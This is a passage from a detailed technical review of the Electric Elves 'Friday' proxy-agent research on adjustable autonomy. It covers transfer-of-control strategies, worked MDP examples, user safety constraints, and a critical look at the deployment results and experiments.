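In the exponential case, a postponement of v minutes multiplies all later growth in the wait cost by e^(−wv). With w = 0.3 and v = 15, this factor is about 0.011, so the team loses very little by waiting for now. The best time to take control back also moves 15 minutes later. Suppose the postponement carries a penalty of 5. If the proxy in the office example postpones the meeting at the moment it asks the user, the strategy scores 44.4, slightly less than the 44.8 it would score without the postponement. The score is lower because there is a good chance that the user will answer within a few minutes, in which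 case the team incurs the penalty unnecessarily.

The postponement is worth more if the proxy delays it. Each minute of delay brings a 0.2 chance of a reply that makes the postponement unnecessary and saves 5, for an expected gain of 1 a minute. But until the proxy postpones, the wait cost grows at its full rate instead of a hundredth of that rate. The gain and the extra wait cost balance after 8.1 minutes. If the proxy asks the user, postpones at 8.1 minutes, and takes control back at 29.5 minutes, the strategy's expected value is 47.3. Only about one user in five will not have answered by 8.1 minutes, so the expected loss from the postponement is about 1.

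The gain depends on how quickly she usually replies. The table shows the best result with and without one 15-minute postponement, using the same values throughout.

| Average reply time | Best strategy without a postponement | Best strategy with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| 5 minutes | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| 20 minutes | 24.4 | 32.9 |
| 60 minutes | 16.6 | 18.7 |
| 10 hours | 14.7 | 10.3 |

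If she replies within a minute on average, the proxy will almost never get as far as postponing. If she takes ten hours, the extra 15 minutes will almost certainly pass without an answer, so the proxy does better to decide at once. Postponing helps most between these extremes, when an answer is unlikely before the costs mount but fairly likely soon afterwards. Scerri and colleagues' graph of the value of a D action shows the same pattern. Their closed formula for the exponential case doesn't follow from their equations, and it gives a negative value whenever replies arrive faster than costs grow. This doesn't affect the general condition of the lemma.

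They also point out that when wait costs grow more slowly, a postponement is worthwhile in fewer situations. After the deadline, a postponement has no value because there are no further wait costs to avoid.

### How many postponements

By the article's third lemma, for any number of postponements (D actions), there are wait costs, reply rates and decision qualities for which the best strategy contains exactly that number. Therefore, neither a fixed limit on postponements nor a rule of always postponing is right in general.

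In the office example, more than one postponement can be worthwhile. The first sets the clock back, so a second one straight away would save very little. But if the user still hasn't answered 15 minutes later, the situation is the same as it was before the first postponement, and a second with the same penalty is worthwhile for the same reason. With a constant penalty of 5, the proxy should therefore postpone again every 15 minutes until the user answers. This resembles the Friday proxy that delayed one meeting almost fifty times, but when replies take five minutes on average, the chance of ever needing a second postponement is 1 percent, and of a third about one in 2,000.

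People tolerate the tenth postponement less than the first, however, so the article suggests a penalty that rises each time. Since the proxy's own decision is always available and is only 35 worse than the user's, a postponement with a penalty above 35 is never worth making. If the penalty doubles each time, from 5 to 10 to 20 to 40, the best strategy has three postponements. If it triples, from 5 to 15 to 45, the best strategy has two. The best strategy has seven if the penalty is 5 for each of the first seven and 40 for any after that.

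Scerri and colleagues generated random problems to test whether long strategies are rare. Each problem had between 3 and 25 possible deciders with random reply rates and decision qualities, an exponential wait cost, and a D action with a random cost and value. One agent could always answer instantly but had the lowest decision quality. In 70 percent of cases the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control, and it was usually shorter than eight moves. When wait costs grew very slowly, the best strategy was mostly a single transfer to the best decision-maker. When they grew fast, it mostly had two moves, giving the best decision-maker a brief chance to decide and then transferring control to the agent. Longer sequences were best at intermediate rates. The 70 percent figure depends on the ranges the researchers chose for the random values, so it does not estimate how often real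 problems need a complex plan. The finding that the best strategy depends on how fast wait costs grow is more general.

### No strategy for every situation

The three lemmas together mean that no strategy is best in every situation, so an agent with a fixed rule can lose a lot of expected utility. Suppose a proxy calculates the 14.5-minute timeout for a user at her workstation, then applies it when she is on the road with her Palm. Its expected utility is 3.1, compared with 16.6 for the right timeout and 14.7 for not asking at all. The opposite mistake, using the 6.2-minute limit in the office, gives 38.9 instead of the possible 44.8. More complex strategies are less sensitive to this kind of error. In the article's comparison, the expected utility of eDeA falls much less sharply than that of e as replies become slower and costs rise faster.

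The model has some support from outside the office. In 2001, Goodrich and colleagues reported on a team of robots that a person controlled remotely. They tested four control systems with different amounts of robot autonomy and measured how performance fell as the operator neglected the robots for longer. Scerri and colleagues represented steering by hand as the strategy e, since the robot could do nothing without the operator, and full autonomy as A. In one intermediate system, the operator set waypoints and the robot worked out how to reach them. They represented this as e with a lower wait cost and a somewhat lower quality of guidance. In the other, which they represented as eDe, the robot could choose its own waypoints within a region that the operator had marked. The resulting curves have the same general shape as the measured ones, with the more autonomous systems losing less from neglect.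 But Scerri and colleagues translated the systems into strategies after the experiment and chose the qualities and costs themselves, so the agreement is a weak test of the model, though it shows that the notation can describe systems designed without it.

The researchers used the model to make predictions for Electric Elves, with the estimates of reply times given above and rougher estimates for everything else. They assumed that the user's judgement was between one and ten times as good as Friday's, and that postponing a full lecture late on a Friday afternoon was about ten times as harmful as postponing a chat among colleagues. They concluded that Friday should never use e, that most strategies should end with Friday deciding, and that it would need different strategies for different meetings and user locations. The policies that Friday later followed agreed with these conclusions. The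 model also implies that if reply rates and wait costs hardly change from one decision to the next, a single strategy may always be appropriate, and a decision tree like the one that failed in Friday could learn it from a few examples.

The authors list several things that the equations leave out. The equations treat each decision separately, although sending a user ten questions at once makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. The agent also ignores what other agents are about to do. If another proxy is going to postpone the meeting anyway, an agent could wait for that and avoid asking its own user. The model also excludes strategies that ask two people at the same time, and it mostly covers timing constraints, not constraints on money or the quality of the combined result.

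The timeout formula assumes one reply rate for the whole wait, which is a problem when the user moves around. Suppose the researcher is at her workstation when the proxy asks, and leaves with her Palm ten minutes later without replying. The planned timeout is still four and a half minutes away. But the wait cost is now growing by 1.8 a minute and the chance of an answer is worth only 0.58, so the proxy should decide immediately.

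## Choosing strategies with a Markov decision process

A timeout planned in advance becomes outdated when the user leaves her workstation. For Electric Elves, Scerri and colleagues therefore computed strategies with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. Its solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state the agent can be in. Under one policy, Friday could keep waiting while its user was at her desk and announce a decision as soon as she left with her Palm.

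### States, actions and value iteration

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state is one possible situation, such as "it is 2:55, the user has the question and she has not replied". A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. A reward is what the agent gains by taking the action, and a loss counts as a negative reward. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the state has to include any part of the past that still matters.

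Let M(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let R(s, a) be the reward for taking it. The value of a state, V(s), is the largest total reward the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σ M(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. Because each value depends on other values, value iteration starts with a rough guess for every state and applies the formula to all of them repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. The best action in each state is then the one that gives the maximum. If time only runs forward to a deadline, a single pass from the last step back to the first, called backward induction, is enough.

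In Scerri and colleagues' general version, each state records who has control, any reply received, and the time, which runs in steps from zero to the deadline. The process ends when someone replies or the deadline arrives. The agent can transfer control to any party able to decide, take a D action, or wait. Waiting leaves control where it is, which makes sense when, for instance, the meeting is hours away and the user can't yet tell whether she will be late.

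A transfer or a wait advances the clock by one step, during which the party in control either replies or does not. A D action takes no time, so nobody can reply during it, and it sets the clock back by the length of the postponement. The reward for a reply is the quality of that party's decision. Each transfer or wait reduces the reward by the increase in the wait cost over the step, and each D action reduces it by a fixed amount. The article's reward table lists these amounts without minus signs, but they only make sense if they are subtracted. Under that reading, the policy with the highest expected reward is the best transfer-of-control strategy in the integral model, with time divided into steps.

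To find the chance of a reply during a step, the agent has to divide the area under the reply density for that step by the chance that no reply has come so far. The article uses the area alone. In the integral model, the density starts at the moment of asking, so for a user who replies in five minutes on average, the area for the tenth minute is only 3 percent. But if nine minutes have already passed without a reply, the chance of a reply in the tenth is 18 percent, the same as in the first.

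If a long silence suggests that the user is out, the state must record how long ago the agent asked. Otherwise, the agent will treat the thirtieth minute of silence like the first. The state can omit this time if the user's reply rate is constant.

### A three-step example

In this example with invented numbers, a proxy has three steps before a deadline. Waiting reduces the team's reward by 0 in the first step, 2 in the second and 8 in the third, whether or not the user replies during that step. She replies with probability 0.4 in each step. Her decision is worth 10 and the proxy's own is worth 4. If the third step ends without a decision, the team gains nothing and the waiting penalties still apply.

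Suppose the proxy asks and then waits through all three steps with no fallback. Its expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 8 = −4 at the start of the third step, 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−4) − 2 = −0.4 at the start of the second, and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = 3.76 at the start of the first. Deciding at once is worth 4, so the proxy would do better not to ask.

If the proxy can take control back, the calculation changes, starting with the last step. At the start of the third step the proxy should decide, because 4 is better than −4. Waiting in the second step is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 4.4, which is better than deciding. Asking at the start is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.4 = 6.64. The resulting strategy is eA, with the timeout after two steps.

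Now suppose the proxy can postpone once, which carries a penalty of 2 and resets the clock to the first step. Its expected value from there is again 6.64, so postponing is worth 4.64. The table shows the value of each move at the start of each step.

| Start of step | Decide | Wait, no postponement left | Wait, postponement still available | Postpone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4.64 |
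| 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 4.78 | 4.64 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.64 | 6.87 | 4.64 |

The best plan, eDeA, is to ask, wait two steps, postpone, wait two more and then decide. It is worth 6.87. The gain over eA is small because the proxy reaches the third step only 36 percent of the time, and postponing is then worth only 0.64 more than deciding.

Postponing is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2.64, the difference between starting again (6.64) and deciding (4). If it costs less than 1.64, the proxy should postpone one step earlier, because postponing is then better than waiting through the second step at a cost of 2. Even a postponement with no cost is not worth using at the start, because the first step of waiting also costs nothing.

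If the proxy can postpone any number of times, the third step leads back to the first, so there is no last step to work backwards from, but value iteration still works. The value is 6.64 with no postponements, 6.87 with one, 6.95 with two and 6.98 with three, and it approaches 7 as more are allowed. This assumes that every postponement carries the same penalty of 2.

### The meeting MDP

For meetings, the group built a general model called the delay MDP, which Friday could fill in for any meeting on its user's calendar. Its states combine the originally scheduled time, the time relative to the meeting as currently scheduled, the meeting's status, and the user's location and response. Each meeting has 2,800 states, mostly because the model divides time very finely. Friday can ask, wait, delay the meeting by various numbers of minutes, cancel it, or announce that its user will or will not attend.

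Friday also needs to know when its user is likely to arrive. The state doesn't record this directly, so the model uses her location to estimate it. The model includes the probability that she moves, for example, from her office to the meeting room in a given interval. If she is outside the department shortly before the meeting starts, the model assigns a low probability to her arriving on time, and she may not come at all. The method assumes that Friday knows which state it is in, so the location reading must be correct. Later work relaxed this assumption.

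The reward function compares three versions of the same commitment: what the team originally expected, what it expects now, and what the agent thinks will happen. A meeting might have been set for 3:00 and then delayed to 3:15, while Friday now believes its user will arrive at 3:30. The function sums the following terms, each with an adjustable weight.

| Term | General meaning | In a meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
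| Reply | Quality of a decision by someone other than the agent | Value of the user's answer |
| f₁, subtracted | How far the team's plans have moved from the original | Price of rescheduling |
| f₂, subtracted | Cost of leaving the team waiting or misinformed | Cost of the attendees' time if the user is late |
| f₃, added | Success of the joint activity | Value of the meeting, plus the user's own contribution if she attends |
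| f₄, a cost | Price of transferring control | Price of the message, higher for a mobile phone than for a dialogue box |

The penalty for rescheduling a meeting depends on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was due to start. It is infinite from the fourth rescheduling onwards, so Friday can never delay a meeting more than three times. If the meeting does not take place, f₃ is zero, so a cancellation loses the meeting's whole value and also incurs the penalty for the change.

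Most of these terms have a counterpart in the integral model, where f₁ is the cost of a D action, part of f₂ is the wait cost, and the rest of f₂ together with f₃ determines the quality of the agent's own decision. The message cost is new and, like the wait costs, has the wrong sign in the article. Without it, an agent would ask whenever there was any chance of a useful reply before the wait cost became high, and users would again get the many trivial questions that adjustable autonomy was meant to prevent.

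An invented example shows how the terms determine the quality of Friday's own decision. A meeting is worth 10 without the user and 16 with her. Keeping the others waiting for 15 minutes lowers that value by 8, and postponing the meeting by 15 minutes lowers it by 3. Friday can't reach her and estimates a 30 percent chance that she will be on time, a 50 percent chance that she will be up to 15 minutes late, and a 20 percent chance that she isn't coming. If Friday says she is not coming, she stays away.

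| What she does | Chance | "She is coming" | "She is not coming" | Delay by 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrives on time | 0.3 | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| Arrives up to 15 minutes late | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Does not come | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | −1 |
| Expected value | | 9.2 | 10 | 10.2 |

Delaying is best by a small margin. In a larger meeting, where the penalty for the same delay might be 4 instead of 3, delaying would be worth 9.2, and Friday should tell the others to start without her. If the sensors then place her in the corridor outside, the chances might change to 80, 15 and 5 percent. Saying that she is coming would be worth 14.1, against 12.3 for the delay, so Friday would change its choice without needing a rule about corridors.

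The group also used an MDP for closing the auction of research presentations. The state includes the quality of the best bid and its lead over the second-best. If everyone has bid and one bid stands out, the auction agent can make a good decision itself and close the auction. If few bids have come in, it does better to wait for more bids, or for the team leader to choose, as long as the speaker still has time to prepare. The model has no D action.

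### A sample policy and the four errors

Chalupsky and colleagues describe one policy that the delay MDP produced for rescheduling. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the start, Friday asks her what to do. If she has not arrived by the start, Friday waits. If she is still missing five minutes after the start, Friday delays the meeting by 15 minutes without her approval. This sequence is eD in strategy notation, but the policy also covers every other course of events. For example, if she arrives one minute after the start, Friday is in a different state with its own action. Scerri and colleagues describe a policy as a combination of many strategies, in which the user's movements determine which one Friday follows.

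Friday therefore looks up the best action again at each step after asking the user, and it can take back control if the user has not answered.

The decision tree cancelled the meeting with the division director because it did not account for how serious a mistake would be. In the MDP, the expected value of cancelling includes the loss from a wrong cancellation, weighted by its probability. This loss is large for an important meeting, so Friday asks its user before cancelling. This safeguard works only if someone has assigned the meeting a high value.

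In a case like the cancelled research meeting, Friday can now compare deciding at once with postponing and asking again. At the start of the third step in the three-step example, deciding is worth 4 and postponing is worth 4.64. Postponing is more attractive when the proxy's own decision would be poor. If that decision were worth only 2, postponing would be worth 3.92, a gain of 1.92 instead of 0.64.

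The limit of three delays ruled out another run of almost 50 delays of five minutes each. Friday also looks ahead, and Scerri and colleagues explain that it prefers one long postponement to a string of short ones because the long one has a higher expected utility.

Scerri and colleagues explain the fourth error, the unwanted presentation, less fully because they omit the details of the volunteering MDP. With a low wait cost and an average reply time of two days, an agent following an MDP policy would keep waiting for Tambe's answer.

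The MDP's decisions are only as good as its probabilities and rewards. Chalupsky and colleagues report that it could learn some of the probabilities, such as the chance that a user would arrive on time, but they set the rewards themselves. A user who disagreed with the rewards needed another way to change what Friday did.

### What users could forbid or require

Users know things about themselves that a designer does not. One may always answer when she is in her office, and another may never want a meeting at lunchtime. Few people could express this as transition probabilities and rewards, and Friday might need an enormous number of meetings to learn it. The group therefore let users state constraints that override the utility calculation. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not harm a human, presented these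 constraints as safety guarantees.

Users entered a constraint in an on-screen tool by choosing values for state features. Some Electric Elves users forbade any state with a 12 pm meeting time, which stopped Friday from rescheduling meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade every action except asking in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at meeting time. One constraint forced Friday to transfer control five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the other attendees something about its user's plans.

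A constraint can forbid a state, forbid an action in a state, require a state or require an action. A policy satisfies a forbidding constraint only if the probability of ever breaking it is zero, and a requiring constraint only if the probability of eventually reaching the required state or taking the required action is one.

Because no chance of a violation is allowed, a constraint can restrict states far from the one the user had in mind. If constraints rule out every action in a state, the state itself becomes forbidden, and so does any action that might lead to it. The same rule then applies to earlier states.

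In the three-step example without the postponement, suppose the user forbids the proxy to decide for her in the third step and also forbids letting the deadline pass without a decision. The proxy then can't wait in the third step either, because there is a 60 percent chance that the deadline will pass undecided. That leaves no allowed action, so the third step is forbidden too. Waiting in the second step might lead to the third, so the proxy must decide in the second step.

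She wanted to keep the decision, but the proxy now takes it from her a step earlier, and the strategy is worth 6.4 instead of 6.64. The result would be the same if she replied 99 percent of the time in each step, because any chance above zero counts. She can't express in the constraint language that she would accept a small risk.

Scerri and colleagues extended value iteration to find the best policy under constraints. Their version replaces each state's single value with three entries: whether the agent might break a forbidding constraint from there, which requirements it is sure to satisfy, and its expected reward. A state violates a forbidding constraint if it does so directly or if any possible next state does, and it satisfies a requirement if it does so directly or if all possible next states do. The algorithm ranks actions first by whether they avoid forbidden outcomes, then by how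 many requirements they meet, and then by expected reward.

Because the algorithm considers reward only after the constraints, it can first propagate the constraints through the state space and discard the actions that violate them, then run ordinary value iteration on the remaining actions. The work per step grows only linearly with the number of constraints.

Two theorems hold for the resulting policy. First, an agent that follows it from a given state has zero probability of breaking a forbidding constraint if and only if the algorithm has not marked that state as unsafe. The proof sorts states by the smallest number of steps in which the agent could reach a violation. The algorithm first marks states that directly violate a constraint, then marks states one step away in the next round, and never marks a state from which no violation is possible. Second, the agent is certain to satisfy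 every requirement if and only if the algorithm lists all of them for its state.

The second theorem has an exception for loops. If the agent could cycle through some states any number of times before meeting a requirement, the algorithm treats the requirement as unmet, even if the agent will eventually meet it with probability one. Such loops should not arise in the meeting MDP, because time only moves forward and the number of delays is limited.

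These guarantees hold within the model and depend on which transitions it treats as possible, not on their exact probabilities. A poor estimate of the user's reply rate therefore doesn't weaken them, but leaving out a possibility does. For example, a user who forbids noon meetings stops her own Friday agent from moving a meeting to noon, but a colleague's Friday can still do it.

Constraints can also conflict. If a user requires Friday to ask her about every meeting but forbids messages in the evening, Friday cannot satisfy both constraints for a meeting at 7 pm. The constraint that forbids an action takes priority, though the designers could reverse this order. Friday can detect the conflict from the computed values and tell the user.

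The ranking is much less helpful when every policy might break some forbidding constraint. The algorithm gives a policy with a 1 percent risk of a violation no preference over one that is certain to cause a violation. If the user in the example forbids the proxy from deciding at any step, and still forbids the deadline from passing undecided, every policy might break a constraint. The algorithm then chooses by expected reward, and the proxy follows eA as if she had set no constraints. She needs the warning about the conflict because the policy doesn't protect her.

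An agent that cannot find a safe policy can ask its user to relax a constraint. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents an algorithm for an agent that does not know which side effects its user would tolerate. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe policy or proving that none exists, and it cannot relax a constraint without permission.

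More recent work also applies guarantees to agents that learn a policy by trial and error, which could do damage before they learn what to avoid. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers formal guarantees that hold both during and after learning, for safety rules that specify states to avoid. For example, a robot may have to reach a goal without hitting objects. Like the Electric Elves algorithm, the method uses value iteration, in a form that gives reliable bounds on its error. These bounds are unnecessary if the probability of reaching an unsafe state must be exactly zero, since the agent then only has to check which transitions are possible.

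### Replies that are wrong

The delay MDP assumes that a user who replies is right. If she tells Friday to delay the meeting by 15 minutes, the model assumes she will be there 15 minutes later. But she may misjudge how late she will be, for example when she is stuck in traffic. The constraints give her input even more weight, because they override every calculation of the team's interests.

In the three-step example without postponement, waiting a second step is worthwhile only if the user's decision is worth more than 9. If her answers are worth 8 because she is sometimes wrong about her own movements, the proxy should wait one step and then decide, for an expected value of 5.6. A proxy that still assumes her answers are worth 10 waits two steps and gets 5.36, a small loss. If her answers are worth only 3, less than the proxy's own decision, the same mistake yields 2.16, compared with 4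 for deciding at once.

The user is nearly always the better judge of her own attendance. The assumption that people judge better is much weaker when they advise a team about a situation they can't fully see. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) points to disaster-response simulations in which human advice sometimes made the agent team perform worse. The person may have the best view of the whole emergency, but it can be impossible to give them an accurate and timely picture of what each agent faces.

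## What seven months of use and the experiments showed

From June to December 2000, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings for the research group, according to Scerri and colleagues. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others had more than 250. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, including regular meetings cancelled because people were travelling. Friday usually decided on half or more of a user's delays itself, and the user made the rest by hand. A meeting that moved several times counts once.

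Chalupsky and colleagues give different totals. Of the 1,128 meetings monitored, the Fridays rescheduled 230 and people rescheduled 55. Together that is a quarter of all meetings, rather than half. Neither article explains the difference. It may come partly from the cancelled meetings that Scerri and colleagues count as delayed. Chalupsky and colleagues may also have counted a meeting once for every user due to attend, which would explain their larger total, but that is a guess. The two accounts differ less on how often Friday acted alone. It moved a fifth of all meetings without a human decision by Chalupsky and colleagues' count, and at least a quarter of a typical user's meetings by Scerri and colleagues' count.

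Both counts show that people and proxies shared the decisions, as the design intended, but not how many of the decisions were good. A 15-minute delay adds one to the total whether it spared the other attendees a wait or annoyed them because the missing person was about to arrive.

The record of the auctions for research presentations is shorter. Scerri and colleagues list seven auctions. The auction agent closed five, and a person decided the other two. The list dates them to 2001, which is a misprint, since another of their tables dates some of the same auctions to 2000. Chalupsky and colleagues add an eighth, in November, which the agent also closed. The agent seldom waited for all nine bids, and once it chose a speaker after four. In July it assigned a talk to a user whose Friday had bid that he was willing but not capable. In one of the two auctions decided by a person, the slot went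 to a visitor.

The agent closed the auction for the 20 July talk after all nine bids were in and chose Paul Scerri, whom a person had picked for the 6 July talk. The team leader had a say in the choice partly to prevent such repeats. USC Viterbi reported in April 2001 that the agents considered who had gone longest without presenting, so either the group added that rule later or something else outweighed it in July.

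### Whether the MDP stopped the serious errors

Scerri and colleagues' strongest claim for the Markov decision process (MDP) is that none of the four serious errors made under the decision trees happened again. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as Friday asking its user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Members of the group later wrote about faulty sensing and learned behaviour that drifted, but the 2002 article does not count these among the errors.

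The limit of three delays per meeting made one of the four errors impossible. The other three only became less likely, so the evidence for the improvement depends on how many chances Friday had to repeat them. If 700 meetings pass without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 230, since at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none. A user with 250 meetings in seven months would then expect roughly one serious error.

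Comparing the MDP with the decision trees would require knowing how many meetings the trees handled, which Scerri and colleagues do not report. If the two designs were equally prone to serious errors and handled the same number of meetings, all four errors would occur under the trees by chance one time in sixteen. If the trees had instead handled only a fifth of all the meetings, the chance would be one in 625, and the case for the MDP would be much stronger. The four errors are only examples of the trees' failures, so the real number may have been higher.

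The date when the MDP replaced the trees is also unclear. Scerri and colleagues write that several people began using the system daily only after the change. But they write that the failures appeared once the trees were running around the clock, and the system had been running around the clock since 1 June 2000. The first part of the seven-month record therefore probably comes from the period when the trees were in use.

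Nobody ran the two designs side by side. The group had measured the trees' accuracy in early tests, but Scerri and colleagues give no comparable figure for the MDP, and note that users' subjective feedback made it hard to tell whether a decision was optimal. The group kept logs and replayed three auctions from them, so it could have made a partial comparison by replaying logged meetings through both designs. That could have shown how often each design would have cancelled an important meeting, though not how a user would have answered a question that Friday never asked her.

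The users were also unusual. Scerri and colleagues' chart of meetings per user lists nine people, including all three authors, and USC Viterbi described Tambe's group as using themselves as guinea pigs. People who have built a proxy know what it can sense and when it will act if they ignore it. They also have reasons to keep using it that an ordinary office worker does not. Most of the users left after December 2000 because they graduated or moved, and a smaller number continued. Their departure is not evidence of whether they liked the system, but it kept the group from collecting another record of the same size.

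### What the users gained and gave up

Scerri and colleagues report that group members hardly ever emailed each other about being late any more, because the Fridays passed the news on. Auctions replaced the emails once used to find a volunteer speaker and announce who it was. A web page showed where everyone was, so people didn't have to hunt for each other. The agents faxed so many lunch orders to a local Subway that its owner joked about having to market to computers.

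These gains are believable but not quantified. Scerri and colleagues give no count of emails or of minutes spent waiting from before June 2000, and they had no comparison group of colleagues without proxies. The same people who set out to reduce waiting also judged that it had fallen.

Users felt they had less privacy when their agents constantly tracked them and posted their whereabouts on the web. Friday makes better decisions with location data that users may not want others to see. Without the GPS receiver, it cannot distinguish a user who is on her way from one who is still at home, so it has to ask her more often or guess. Friday can use the receiver without publishing her location, since the other proxies need to know only whether she will be on time. Security was a separate worry, because the agents held users' credit card numbers to pay for lunch.

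Some users adapted to their agents, preferring to arrive a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. This helped the other attendees, but it means that some of the fall in waiting time may have come from users' caution rather than from good decisions by Friday. The habit also suggests that Friday sometimes delayed meetings that its users would have left alone, which a count of serious errors would miss.

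Other users used Friday to avoid giving talks, which its designers had not planned. A person who does not want to give a talk normally has to tell the team leader, but in the auctions Friday could report in its bid that its user was unwilling. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues treated social norms as one of the project's main lessons, alongside privacy and adjustable autonomy. The reward function had no term for this behaviour. It was based on finding a good speaker with enough time to prepare, and a bid counted as information about the user, though a user might also send one to avoid an awkward conversation.

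### The policies and the equations

Scerri and colleagues also tested whether the MDP's policies matched the strategies that were best according to their equations. They calculated the expected utility of four strategies for two kinds of meeting and three user locations, and compared the results with the strategy Friday followed in each case. They included only cases where the user stayed in one place, because the equations assume a constant reply rate.

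| Meeting and user's location | A | e | eA | eDA | Strategy Friday followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, active participant, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDeDA |
| Small, active participant, away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDeA |
| Small, active participant, at meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 | eA |
| Large, passive participant, in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDeA |
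| Large, passive participant, away from department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDeA |
| Large, passive participant, at meeting place | 14.5 | −700 trillion | 25.1 | 23.5 | eA |

Strategy e (waiting without limit) again had enormous losses because the wait cost grows exponentially. The policies avoided e and ended with Friday making the decision, as the equations predicted.

In four of the six cases, however, Friday postponed the meeting twice before it asked anyone. Scerri and colleagues explain that it did this to gain time for its uncertainty to fall. The equations leave out this benefit, so the researchers set aside the opening postponements and report an exact match for the rest, apart from a slight discrepancy in the first case. As printed, the first case matches too. Setting aside the postponements is a large allowance, because they use up two of the three that Friday may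 make for any meeting and are the part of the strategy that the other attendees would notice most.

The values in the table also support complicated strategies less than the article's general argument does. The strategy eA, with the timeout at the best moment, is best or tied for best in five of the six rows and 0.15 behind in the other. By these figures, a proxy that always asked and then took the decision back at the right time would have lost almost nothing. Scerri and colleagues had predicted that Friday would need different strategies for different situations. That holds if eA with a short timeout and eA with a long one are two strategies, but they treat these as one when counting the possible strategies.

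Even a perfect match would be limited evidence, because the same people wrote the equations and the MDP and put similar assumptions into both. It would show that the MDP solved the problem they gave it, but not that this problem resembled the one their colleagues faced. Their records of real meetings help a little. The number of moves Friday made before a decision, not counting waiting, varied from meeting to meeting, so the policies did adapt to circumstances.

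The auctions were a more practical test. The wait cost was the same every week and the bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern, so in theory one fixed strategy would be enough. Scerri and colleagues replaced the auction MDP with three lines of code for eA and ran both versions on the logs of three past auctions. The table shows how much of the available time was left when each version closed the auction.

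| Auction | Bids | MDP | Three lines of eA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 July 2000 | 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 27 July 2000 | 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 August 2000 | 8 | 29% | 23% |

The results of the two versions differed by at most six percentage points, or just under six hours in a four-day auction. The MDP responded more closely to each new bid, but this made little difference. Three auctions are a small sample, but this is the only place where the group learned something usable from the theory. The equations predicted that the more elaborate method was unnecessary, so the group could remove it.

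The randomly generated groups of deciders and the comparison with Goodrich and colleagues' neglected robots are weaker evidence, because Scerri and colleagues chose the input values, or their ranges, for both. The random groups do show how much the best strategy can vary. When wait costs grew at a moderate rate, no single strategy length accounted for more than about 35 percent of the best strategies.

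Scerri and colleagues also applied the equations to Horvitz's LookOut. With no wait cost, the equations give the same choice between acting and asking as Horvitz's method. As the wait cost grows, asking becomes less valuable, until acting is the better choice for an email on which Horvitz's method would still ask. They did not test this with LookOut's users.

### What the constraints removed

To measure the effect of the constraints that users could impose on Friday, Scerri and colleagues collected every user's constraints, ten distinct ones in all. They added these one at a time, in five different orders, to a meeting MDP with 2,760 states and counted the policies that were still possible.

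All ten together ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states and reduced the average number of allowed actions in each remaining state from 3.3 to 2.5. The paper describes the overall effect as a 50 percent reduction in the size of the strategy space, measured on a logarithmic scale. A policy picks one action in every state, so the number of possible policies is the product of the number of choices in each state. That number fell by far more than half, because halving the logarithm of a number leaves its square root. If there were 10^1,000 policies at the start, there would be 10^500 at the end.

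The ten constraints also cut the time needed to compute a policy by 28 percent, and by 53 percent for an enlarged model with 4,400 states. Each figure is an average over 25 runs.

The ten constraints still left an enormous number of policies, and no single user had supplied as many as ten constraints. Users therefore could not have specified Friday's behaviour by rules alone, and the MDP still had to choose among the remaining policies. The experiment did not measure how often a constraint changed what Friday would otherwise have done or whether users were glad of the change, though these mattered most to them.

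### Changing the weights

Scerri and colleagues set the weights in the reward function by hand: 2 for the penalty for rescheduling, 1 for the cost of keeping the others waiting, and 0.25 for the value of the meeting without the user. To test how much the policy depended on these weights, they varied one at a time, computed a new policy for each value, and counted the states in which the agent would ask the user, delay the meeting, or announce that the user was or was not attending.

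As the rescheduling penalty increased, the policy delayed meetings in fewer states and announced in more states that the user was not attending. The number of states in which it asked the user first rose and then fell. Scerri and colleagues had not seen this pattern reported before, and one might instead expect an agent to ask steadily more often as the penalty for its actions increases.

They explain that when rescheduling would do little harm, Friday can decide alone, because a mistaken delay matters little. When it would do a great deal of harm, Friday can be sure that it should not delay. In between, the right choice depends on what the user is going to do, which she knows best.

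The same pattern appears in the earlier example, where the user had a 30 percent chance of being on time, 50 percent of being late and 20 percent of not coming. The table keeps those values but varies the penalty for a delay, and compares Friday's best choice on its own with the value of knowing her answer.

| Penalty for a 15-minute delay | Friday's best choice alone | Value | Value if she answers | Gain from her answer |
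| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Delay | 13.2 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | Delay | 10.2 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | Say she is not coming | 10 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| 8 | Say she is not coming | 10 | 11.8 | 1.8 |

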